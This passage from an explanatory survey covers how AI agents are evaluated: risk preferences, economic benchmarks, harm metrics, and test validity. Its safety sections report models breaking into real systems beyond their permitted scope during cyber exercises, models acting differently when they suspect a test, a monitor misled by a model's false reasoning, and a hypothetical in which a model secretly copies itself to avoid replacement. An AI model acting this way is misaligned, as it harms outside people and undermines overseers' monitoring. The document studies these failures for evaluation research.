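The smaller gaps with cards are weak evidence of better coherence. Most details on the cards favoured the safe option, which the models already chose nearly every time under the gain wording, so any extra reason to choose it would narrow the gap. Also, in half the scenarios both options save the same number on average. An agent that cares only about averages would lose nothing there by choosing based on the wording, so the test doesn't show how much an agent would sacrifice because of wording.

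None of these models reasoned at length before answering. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models and found that gain or loss wording strongly affected conversational models but not reasoning models. Their comparisons of related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes this difference. Advice may be harder to protect from wording than choices between gambles. Chandramouli and Gernand report that *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that restating a probability as a gain or a loss changed the type of recommendation in about a third of high-stakes cases, mostly to or from an uncertain answer.

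### Three attitudes to risk

If an agent's choices are coherent enough, researchers can estimate what it prefers. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, adapted an early framework for this from research on people. It gives each amount of money x a value v(x) and each probability p a weight w(p):

v(x) = x^(1−σ) for gains, and −λ(−x)^(1−σ) for losses

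w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α)

*Risk aversion* is a preference for a guaranteed amount over a gamble with a higher average payoff. It corresponds to σ above 0. A coin toss for $100 or nothing averages $50, but if σ = 0.5 and the agent doesn't distort probabilities, the toss has a value of 0.5 × √100 = 5. A guaranteed $25 has the same value, since √25 = 5.

*Loss aversion* means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain, and corresponds to λ above 1. A coin toss that wins $15 or loses $10 has an average gain of $2.50. An agent with λ = 2 and σ = 0 values the toss at 0.5 × 15 − 2 × 0.5 × 10 = −2.5, so it refuses.

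*Probability weighting* means treating probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. If the weighting parameter α is 0.7, a 1% chance gets a weight of 5.4%. If α is 1, every weight equals the actual probability.

Risk aversion is compatible with expected utility, because an extra dollar may be worth less to someone who already has many. Loss aversion generally isn't, because it depends on what the agent regards as its starting point. Probability weighting generally isn't either, because it replaces the true probabilities.

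To estimate σ and α, Jia and colleagues used two lists of 14 choices. In the first, option A pays $20 with probability 0.3 and $5 otherwise, while B pays a prize with probability 0.1 and $2 otherwise. The prize rises from $34 to $850 over the list. In the second, A pays $20 with probability 0.9 and $15 otherwise, while B pays a prize of $27 to $65 with probability 0.7 and $2 otherwise. For two gains x > y, where x has probability p, the value of a gamble is v(y) + w(p)(v(x) − v(y)). The formulas give the smallest listed prize at which each of three agents would switch to B.

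| Agent | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral (σ = 0, α = 1) | $92 | $28 |
| Risk-averse (σ = 0.5, α = 1) | $300 | $34 |
| Risk-averse, overweights small chances (σ = 0.5, α = 0.7) | $150 | $41 |

Risk aversion delays the switch in both lists. Overweighting small probabilities makes the switch earlier in the first list, where the prize is unlikely, and later in the second. A researcher using only one list couldn't tell the two attitudes apart.

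A third list contains gambles with both gains and losses. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) notes that λ measures loss aversion only in such gambles. One row offers a choice between the coin toss above and a smaller one with a gain or loss of $2. In the next row, the smaller toss has a gain of only $0.50 but the same $2 loss. If an otherwise risk-neutral agent chooses the smaller toss in the first of these rows and the larger one in the second, its λ must be between about 1.63 and 1.81.

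Jia and colleagues repeated the test 300 times per model and compared the averages with results from people.

| | Risk aversion (σ) | Probability weighting (α) | Loss aversion (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 1.18 | 1.48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.31 | 0.76 | 6.32 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.50 | 0.88 | 2.33 |
| People | 0.48 | 0.69 | 3.47 |

All three models were risk-averse and loss-averse, but to very different degrees. Without probability weighting, a coin toss for $100 or nothing is worth a guaranteed $17 at GPT-4 Turbo's σ and $37 at Claude's.

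These estimates depend on the prompt as well as the model. When the prompt asked the models to consider a person with a randomly assigned age, sex, education, marital status and place of residence, GPT-4 Turbo's σ fell to 0.26 and Claude's λ to 2.60. The format also assumes coherent choices without testing for them, because a model had to answer each list with a single switching row and could not switch back and forth.

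### Newer models and expected value

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna et al., 2026) estimated each agent's *certainty equivalent*, the certain amount that the agent finds as good as a gamble, by presenting each choice 50 times. The basic gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing with equal probability. The certain amounts were whole numbers of tokens, so an agent that gambles rather than take 9 but accepts 10 has a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, which the researchers treat as risk-neutral. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

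Older models more often chose against expected value because of details in the scenario. Most of them still stated an expected value when they did this, and it was rarely wrong, so better arithmetic alone doesn't explain how newer models differ. The researchers suggest that newer models give the same answer under different wordings because they apply the same calculation every time. If so, their consistency reflects a procedure more than a settled attitude to risk.

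Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent shifted by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the certain amounts appeared together or one at a time, while those of the other three leading models tested this way didn't shift. These figures measure spread, so Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, although the paper's text describes it as the most stable. Opus 5 also chose more cautiously for a person (7.98) than for itself (9.10) or another AI (9.48), while GPT-5.6 Sol's figure was 9.50 in all three cases.

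Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which was risk-neutral for gambles worth $10 on average, accepted certain amounts about 8% below the average when gambles were worth $10 million. The discount that Claude Sonnet 5 accepted rose from 10% to 24% over the same range. A company that tested an agent with small sums could therefore misjudge how it would handle large ones. The study used only even odds, so its data can't be used to estimate probability weighting, and a model that underweights a 50% chance would look risk-averse.

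### The EconEvals benchmarks

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) measures ability and tendency with separate sets of tests. The ability tests are three simulated business tasks with a known optimum. The agent has 100 attempts at each task, can look up past results and keeps notes between attempts.

In *procurement*, the agent buys equipment within a budget without knowing how effective each product is. The number of workers the equipment can support is the geometric mean of the total effectiveness in each category. Totals of 2, 4 and 8 support ∛(2 × 4 × 8) = 4 workers, but if any category's total is zero, the equipment supports none. The score is the number of workers supported by the agent's best plan divided by the optimal number.

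In *scheduling*, the agent assigns workers to tasks without knowing their preferences. After each attempt, it learns of one or more *blocking pairs*, a worker and a task that would both be better matched with each other than with their current matches. The score is 1 minus the ratio of blocking pairs in the final assignment to the average number in a random assignment. If the final assignment has 10 blocking pairs and random assignments average 40, the agent scores 75%.

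In *pricing*, the agent sets prices while demand changes in a regular pattern that it has to discover. The score is its profit over the last 50 rounds as a percentage of the highest possible profit. The table shows six of the eight models at the hardest level.

| Model | Procurement | Scheduling | Pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6 | 86.1 | 71.9 |
| GPT-5 | 75.6 | 90.5 | 58.9 |
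| o4-mini | 60.9 | 19.8 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0 | 45.7 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.6 | 10.9 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 9.0 | 3.2 | 46.7 |

In scheduling, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than a rule that repeatedly picks a reported blocking pair at random and matches its two members. The rule scored 76.0. The models that scored well rarely proposed an assignment containing a blocking pair that had already been reported to them. In the easiest pricing task, Gemini 3 Pro anticipated most of the changes in demand, while GPT-5 adapted much less effectively.

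Fish and colleagues also calculated an *exploration rate*, the share of an agent's proposals that differed from one another. Newer reasoning models generally had higher rates in procurement, but exploration rates had no consistent relationship with scores across procurement and scheduling. In four of the six combinations of task and difficulty, the correlation was modest and not statistically significant. When the researchers told Gemini 1.5 Pro how many attempts it had and how they would score it, its exploration rate in the hardest procurement task rose from 0.35 to 0.52, but its score fell from 35.5 to 11.1. The overall fall in scores was not statistically significant.

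The researchers therefore treat the exploration rate as a tendency rather than an ability. That is reasonable for this metric, which counts a trivial change to a plan as much as an informative experiment. But evidence from so few models doesn't show that exploration is unimportant in these tasks.

### The EconEvals litmus tests

Fish and colleagues use *litmus tests* to measure how an agent tends to balance competing goals when there is no correct balance. Each test produces a litmus score for the tendency, a *competency score* for whether the agent can do the task when the goal is clear, and a *reliability score* for how consistent its choices are.

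| Test | Litmus score | Competency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency or equality | 0 for the most equal pay, 1 for the highest revenue | Pursues either goal when told to | 1 minus the standard deviation between runs |
| Patience | The annual interest rate that best fits the choices | Chooses correctly when told the rate | 1 minus the average gap between its choices and those the rate implies |
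| Collusion | 0 for the competitive price, 1 for the price that maximises joint profit | Finds the best price with no competitor | 1 minus the standard deviation between runs |

In the first test, the agent assigns tasks to four workers for 30 rounds. Larger tasks pay more, and giving them to the most productive workers raises revenue. Equal pay costs the company about 30% of the highest possible revenue. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.69, and the other 15 models scored below 0.35. Gemini 3 Pro's competency of 0.98 and reliability of 0.89 suggest that it preferred efficiency, not that it was unable to equalise pay.

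Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.19 with a competency of 0.97, so it could do the task, but its reliability was only 0.65. Every run scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8, so the balance it struck varied widely between runs. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation much above 0.5, so reliability ranges only from about 0.5 to 1, and 0.65 is near the low end. The patience test has a similar floor, since random choices score 0.5.

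A test of patience offers the agent a choice between $100 now and a larger sum later. At an interest rate of 5%, the agent should wait a year for anything above $100 × e^0.05 = $105.13. GPT-5's choices fitted rates of 4.7% to 5.4% over periods from one month to five years. Gemini 3 Pro's fitted 24.8% for one month but 9.0% for five years, so no single rate describes its choices well. The high one-month rate could still be sensible if a few extra dollars aren't worth the wait.

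To check whether irrelevant details mattered, the researchers tested six models with 36 different names for the user. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in interest rates, and the names had no significant effect overall.

The collusion test has two agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. GPT-4o scored 0.71 and GPT-5 scored 0.04. Both passed all three competency runs, in which the agent has to find the best price without a competitor. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.29 and priced fairly consistently (reliability 0.82), but it failed all three competency runs, so its score may reflect poor pricing rather than a mild tendency to collude.

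### Choosing for someone else

Researchers disagree about whether an agent that acts for someone else should depart from expected utility in the ways people do. Jia and colleagues ask whether models should mirror people's biases or correct them. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) considers agents that copy their users' risk attitudes and agents whose risk attitudes developers set or tightly limit.

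The best argument for treating these departures as errors is that they cost the client money over many decisions. An agent with λ = 2 refuses the coin toss that wins $15 or loses $10. If it gets 100 such offers and judges each one separately, it gives up $250 on average. Accepting every offer would lose money overall less than 2% of the time, so even a cautious client would probably want the agent to accept them all.

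The best argument against requiring agents to maximise expected utility is that the client has to live with the result, and some decisions happen only once. Mikaelson and colleagues asked models to invest a teachers' pension fund, in one version by choosing between a certain return of 6% a year and an even chance of 12% or 2%, which averages 7%. Claude Opus 5 chose the certain 6%, arguing that a shortfall could mean cuts to pensions while a surplus would bring only modest benefits. This is a good reason not to maximise the average return, but it is compatible with expected utility, because the shortfall can be assigned a large negative utility. A client who knowingly dislikes losses more than expected utility would justify is a harder case, because an agent that overrules that client replaces the client's judgement with its own.

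The first argument is stronger for small, repeated decisions, and the second is stronger for large, unique ones. Neither justifies preference cycles or choices that depend on wording, since no client benefits from them. The second argument also doesn't justify copying the average person. The people in Jia and colleagues' comparison had an average λ of 3.47 with a standard deviation of 3.92, so the average would suit few of them.

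A more useful test would specify the client's attitude and measure how well the agent follows it. The competency part of the patience test already does this for interest rates, and the 15 models that took it chose correctly at least 94% of the time. But few clients could state their own λ, so an agent would also need to estimate it, perhaps by asking them about a few simple gambles.

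## Safety of decisions

An agent can serve its client's preferences well and still harm someone else. Suppose the traveller's card is declined while the agent is paying for the Denver booking, and the agent can see a colleague's card number in the same inbox. Using that card would complete the booking, but nobody gave the agent permission to spend that money.

A *safe decision* keeps the risk of harm within a stated limit while the agent pursues its task. The limit needs to specify whether it applies to each decision or to a series of decisions, because risk accumulates. If each decision carries an independent 1% risk of harm, the chance of at least one harm over 100 decisions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

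### Limits and penalties

Let R be the total reward in a run and C the total cost, a number for the harm the agent does. The *constrained* objective is

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where E is the average over runs and d is the limit. A common alternative subtracts a penalty for harm:

maximise E[R] − m × E[C]

Here m is the amount of reward that would make up for one unit of harm. In the first form the developer chooses how much harm is acceptable, and in the second the developer chooses m.

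Suppose a completed trip adds 1 to the score and an unauthorised payment subtracts 1. The last three columns of the table give the penalised scores of three policies under different penalties for unauthorised payments.

| Policy | Trips completed | Unauthorised payments | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before every payment | 70% | 0.1% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Ask if something looks unusual | 85% | 1% | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
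| Never ask | 95% | 6% | 0.89 | 0.65 | −0.25 |

With a limit of 2%, the second policy is the best of the three. The penalty leads to the same choice if m is between 2 and about 17. A lower m favours never asking, and a higher m favours asking every time.

The two forms can favour different policies when the rewards change. If each trip becomes worth 10 and m stays at 5, never asking scores 9.2 and the second policy scores 8.45. The agent would stop asking, and unauthorised payments would rise sixfold because trips had become more valuable. A 2% limit on unauthorised payments would still rule out never asking.

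The limit also has a weakness, because it does not penalise harm below it. An agent that may switch between policies at random could skip the questions in a fifth of its bookings. It would then complete 87% of trips with exactly 2% unauthorised payments. This would double the harm to raise completion by two percentage points. A developer can avoid this by adding a penalty that also applies below the limit.

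Both forms use average cost, which can hide rare, large losses. An average loss of $2 per booking could mean $2 every time or $2,000 once in a thousand bookings. For severe harms, a limit on the probability of losses above a set size is more suitable.

### Harm, severity and refusal

Researchers use five main measures:

- *harm rate*, the share of runs with at least one violation
- *severity-weighted cost*, the total harm, with worse violations counting for more, divided by the number of runs
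- *refusal of harmful requests*, the share of them that the agent declines
- *needless refusal*, the share of harmless requests that it declines
- *completion without violation*, the share of harmless tasks that it finishes without breaking a rule

Suppose three agents each receive 100 ordinary booking tasks and 50 requests to commit fraud. Agent A does nothing. Agent B completes 80 of the bookings and breaks a rule in four of them. Three of these violations cost $20 each, and one costs $2,000. Agent C completes 92 bookings and breaks a rule in 12 of them, and each violation costs $20.

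| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate on bookings | 0% | 4% | 12% |
| Average cost of harm per booking | $0 | $20.60 | $2.40 |
| Harmful requests refused | 100% | 96% | 80% |
| Harmless requests refused | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| Bookings completed without violation | 0% | 76% | 80% |

Agent A has a perfect harm rate but is useless as a booking agent, because it refuses requests needlessly and completes no bookings. A harm rate therefore means little without a figure for needless refusals or completed bookings. B has a lower harm rate than C, but one expensive mistake makes its average cost almost nine times as high. C also completes more bookings cleanly, though it helps with far more fraud. The choice between B and C therefore depends on who will use the agent and for what.

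Even doing nothing can harm people who rely on the agent. For example, a traveller whose flight has been cancelled may be stranded if the agent declines to rebook.

A rate of real harm is uncertain when it is measured over few runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is a rate of 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 35%.

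The count also depends on what the researchers detect. AISI used an automated monitor to find cheating in other tests and checked it against examples that people had identified. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. This is reasonable as long as false alarms, which inflate the rates, are rare.

### When a test finds no violations

A test of a rare harm will often find none at all. If violations have probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time solves

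(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If an agent commits no violations in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate p is approximately −ln(0.05) / n, or about 3/n, when p is small. Zero violations in 300 runs therefore gives an upper bound of about 1%. A single violation in those runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Showing at the same confidence level that a harm occurs in fewer than one run in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a violation.

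The 3/n bound assumes that runs are independent and that every violation is detected. Three hundred runs of one booking task without a violation provide little evidence about a different task. If a monitor catches only half of all violations, the bound doubles to 6/n.

An agent that takes no unsafe actions in a test may still take them occasionally. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of an attack in which another developer's model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. None of eight released Claude models carried out the attack, while a version deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs. The error bar on that 38% ran from about 26% to 52%, which is consistent with about 50 runs. If each released model also had about 50 runs, a result of zero for any one of them would be compatible with a true attack rate of up to about 6%.

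### Benchmarks for agent safety

An early benchmark, *MACHIAVELLI* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023), used 134 text adventure games. Labels on the scenes let the researchers count deception, harm and the pursuit of power as well as game points. In one scene, for example, a woman with a gun offers to spare the player from the mines in return for a favour, and the agent can help her, pretend to help her or choose the mines. The researchers found some tension between earning points and behaving ethically, but also found ways to reduce harm without giving up all of the points.

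*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents with simulated tools carry out harmful requests. It has 110 malicious tasks, or 440 with variations, in 11 categories such as fraud and harassment. Leading models of the time often complied even without a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training.

AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes as well as whether it refuses. The two should be reported separately because a low harm score can come from incompetence. Suppose one agent accepts 80% of harmful requests but completes only 30% of the steps in those tasks, while another accepts 40% and completes 90%. Their harm scores would be 24% and 36%, although the first agent is twice as willing to help.

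*Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider set of failures, including harm that an agent causes by accident. It has 2,000 cases in 349 simulated environments. None of the 16 agents tested reached a safety score of 60%, and telling them to be careful was not enough to fix the problem. These results describe models from 2024, so they are more useful as a guide to test design than as evidence about current agents.

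More recent tests more closely resemble an agent's ordinary work. In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. Counting only the more severe cases is a simple form of severity weighting. It keeps many trivial violations from obscuring a few serious ones, but it treats every case above the cut-off as equally bad.

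### Whether answers predict actions

Researchers can test safety with far fewer resources by describing a situation and asking the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that such answers don't support conclusions about agents. To draw such conclusions, a researcher has to assume that the answers match how the same model behaves inside a harness, and that behaviour in the tested situations carries over to others. They concentrate on the first assumption.

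They illustrate the problem with a model that is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that it has found an email about its retirement and could secretly copy itself, then answers whether it would. An agent in that position would instead receive office messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, a list of files and a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade, without being told that it faced a moral choice.

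Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify four differences between answering and acting:

| | Answering a questionnaire | Acting as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A short text that highlights the moral issue | Long, mixed material in which the issue may be implicit |
| Output | Usually one of a few listed options | Actions that the agent assembles from many small steps |
| Interaction | Usually a single reply | Repeated feedback from the environment |
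| Processing | No memory of earlier sessions | Planning and memory that the harness supports |

Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks because it concerns ability. For example, they cite a harness that raised a model's success at an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to 74%. This shows that a harness can change what a model is able to do, but not that it can make the model more willing to cause harm.

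AgentHarm and a study of web-browsing agents found that models usually refuse harmful requests in a chat but often carry them out as agents. In another experiment, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in tasks where it acted as an agent. A questionnaire would have given false reassurance about the model's behaviour as an agent, which the training had failed to fix.

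A questionnaire can be useful without predicting each action. Suppose three models choose the harmful option in 1%, 2% and 4% of described scenarios, and cause harm in 10%, 20% and 40% of runs as agents. The questionnaire underestimates the harm tenfold but ranks the models correctly. A company could use it to choose between the models, but not to decide whether any of them was safe enough. Showing that models' answers differ from their actions doesn't rule out that the answers rank the models correctly.

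Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the question empirical and still open, describe their evidence as preliminary, and accept that questionnaires may be valid for models that only chat. They propose testing any safety assessment on models that researchers have trained to behave dangerously. If the assessment can't identify these models across several harnesses, it can't be said to measure the tendency to behave dangerously.

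Until a questionnaire passes such a test, its critics have the stronger case when it is used to assess agents. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) adds to that case by recreating the AISI incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. The thin descriptions in questionnaires can't explain this gap, because the model was asked about the situation it was in. Models from other developers showed similar results, but the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5. If the gap between answers and actions varies from model to model, even a ranking based on answers may be wrong.

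### Discounting evidence of real harm

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed them to be simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that some of the models had discounted strong evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly.

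Expected utility shows why an agent's belief that it is in a simulation is a poor excuse for an attack. Let q be the probability that the surroundings are real. If finishing the exercise is worth 1 and the harm from attacking a real company is 1,000, proceeding is worthwhile only if 1,000q is less than 1, so q must be below 0.1%. An agent that was 99% sure it was in a simulation should still have stopped. The figure of 1,000 is illustrative, but if the harm is large, the agent should stop unless it is almost certain that the surroundings are simulated.

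Anthropic used two kinds of experiment to separate errors of belief from errors of choice. To test belief, it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the history. The copies were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system, so the same model could recognise the evidence when it had no task to finish.

The researchers tested the model's choices by restarting a run from a chosen point, changing the evidence and recording what the model did next. When the evidence made it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. More accurate beliefs about its surroundings would probably not have been enough to prevent the attack.

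Claude Opus 4.7 failed differently, recognising that its target was a real company but assuming that the exercise covered it. The table shows how often the model acted against the target after each change to the evidence.

| Evidence added | Acted against the target | Of which more than reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
| A banner forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
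| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

A sign that access was forbidden had a large effect, while more proof that the company was real had almost none. A single harm rate for both models would not show that they needed different corrections.

A single run can also misrepresent how a model usually behaves. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, which looks like good judgement, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped in only about 5% of the reruns. An agent also can't choose a safe action that the harness doesn't offer. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the exercise after accidentally making it impossible, but the harness gave it no way to end the run. It tried to give up seven more times, and it also went on to break into outside systems.

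The incidents also exposed a weakness in automated counting. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. A harm rate calculated with access to the reasoning would have been far too low because the monitor treated the model's false justifications as valid.

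### From incidents to rates

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe as these four, which comprised seven runs, or about one run in 69 million. This rate is almost useless for estimating the models' tendencies, because few of those transcripts would have put a model in a comparable position.

Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulated exercise to estimate models' tendency to take severely harmful actions. Another model controlled the environment, and the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. The metric was the share of 150 runs in which a model took at least one such action, for example planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system.

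| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |

These rates don't predict how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use, because the model running the environment actively tried to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often impossible tasks with unclear permission occur in practice. Small differences, such as the two points between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, could easily be due to chance. The gap between Mythos 5 and the other models is too large for that, and it fits the other evidence about Mythos 5. But Anthropic saw no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its tests before release, because none of them combined mixed signs about whether the situation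 was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution.

### Safety and capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. A safety benchmark with this correlation adds little to a capability benchmark. The correlation is likely when a test depends on knowledge, such as recognising that a command will delete a customer's files.

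Scores that depend on willingness don't consistently rise or fall with capability. In Anthropic's comparison of eight models, Mythos 5.1, which the company describes as the most capable, caused severe harm less than half as often as Mythos 5 but more often than Sonnet 5. *PropensityBench* also found a weak relationship between capability and the misuse of dangerous tools.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models. Anthropic started from the same partly trained version of Mythos 5 to produce both the model it released and a copy given more exercises in respecting boundaries, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. A grader scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The average was 5.2 for the starting version, 2.8 for the copy with the extra exercises and 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic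 had left out early versions of these exercises partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and it now considers leaving them out a mistake.

An agent's capability can also raise or lower its harm rate. A weak agent may cause little harm because its attacks fail, or a great deal because it overlooks dangers. Reporting attempted violations separately from successful ones reveals the failed attacks.

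### When the model suspects a test

In every severely harmful run that Anthropic reviewed from the simulated exercise, the model believed its surroundings were fake in some way. It was right, which makes the measured rate hard to interpret.

In 96% of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

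Suppose a model treats a share a of its runs as tests, and causes harm at rate h₁ in those runs and h₀ in the others. The measured rate is

a × h₁ + (1 − a) × h₀

The table compares a test where a is 96% with real use where it is 20%. All the rates are invented.

| Model | Harm rate in the test | Harm rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves better when it suspects a test (h₁ = 1%, h₀ = 10%) | 1.4% | 8.2% |
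| Behaves worse when it suspects a test (h₁ = 10%, h₀ = 1%) | 9.6% | 2.8% |

The same suspicion of being tested could make a test far too reassuring or far too alarming. AISI's 96% is not exactly the a in this formula, because a model can consider the possibility of a test and reject it, or accept it and behave as usual. But a rate this high leaves very few runs for comparison. The model would consider the possibility in 480 of 500 runs, and if the other 20 contained no violations, the true violation rate for such runs could still be as high as about 14%.

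Other measures of test awareness are much lower because they count different things. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found, based on readings of the model's internal state, that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. The company gave little indication of whether those choices became better or worse. Written reasoning is an even less certain guide, because a model may mention its suspicions less often without having fewer of them. According to the news site Forkast, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that the fall wasn't clearly an improvement.

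Experiments that change what a model believes about the test are more informative, though their results don't all agree. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested the effect of adding one line telling the model that its environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it used a single artificial environment designed to tempt the model.

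*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested had no significant effect on its success rate, but telling it a purpose for the test changed the rate substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect purposes. The models with the largest gaps also guessed the test's purpose wrong most often.

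These findings make it unsafe to correct a harm rate by assuming that models always behave better when observed. They also don't justify dismissing harmful actions because the model thought they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such actions as important evidence of a failure. The incidents that Anthropic assessed support this recommendation, because a model that is willing to cause harm in simulations is dangerous whenever it mistakes the real world for one.

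## Whether a metric measures the ability it names

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. If a model's harm rate changes when it suspects it is being tested, the rate reflects that suspicion as well as the model's willingness to cause harm. Similarly, an agent that rarely presses the best button in a repeated-choice task may explore too little, or it may misread the record of past rounds.

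The term *construct validity* comes from psychology. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, used it for tests of traits that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. A *construct* is an attribute that researchers suppose people have and that affects their test results. No outside measure of anxiety is good enough to serve as the standard, since a psychiatrist's rating may be no more accurate than the test. Researchers therefore check whether the scores fit a theory of how the construct relates to other things, which Cronbach and Meehl call a *nomological network*. For example, scores on an anxiety test should correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. If the scores also correlated with social class, the test might be measuring academic ambition.

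Cronbach and Meehl treat validity as a matter of degree. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in scores reflects something other than creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires creativity, then tentatively at least 0.60² = 36% of the reliable variation reflects creativity. The share that reflects creativity is therefore probably between 36% and 84%.

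### From a score to an ability

The step from "this agent scored well on an exploration test" to "this agent explores well" has at least four premises.

| Premise | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The task requires the ability | In a short game, an agent finds the best button by luck |
| Other abilities don't limit the score | An agent explores enough but misreads the results |
| No shortcut earns a good score | An agent passes many of τ-bench's airline tasks by doing nothing |
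| Equivalent wording gives the same result | New button names change the agent's choices |

Adapting a human test for models can remove the need for the ability it was designed to measure. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) gave models a working memory test in which a player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening empty ones. People normally have to remember which boxes they have opened, but the models received a full history in every prompt. When people also saw the history, their average score rose from 0.900 to 0.981. The adapted test therefore measures how well a model uses information, as the researchers acknowledge, and hardly measures memory.

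Other abilities can still limit the score. GPT-5 scored 0.631 when it saw the boxes only as an image and 0.989 when it also got a text description. The lower score more likely reflects trouble reading the image than trouble using the information, since GPT-5 used the same information almost perfectly once it was also in text. The researchers instead conclude that models struggle to use information they already have.

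R-Judge asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe, and its main score is F1. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that a program that always answers "unsafe" outscores five of the 21 models, even though all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. About 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so the program labels those 301 correctly and the other 270 incorrectly, which gives an F1 of 602 / (602 + 270) = 0.690. Averaging the accuracy on safe and unsafe records would give the program only 0.5.

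### Codes, names and answer formats

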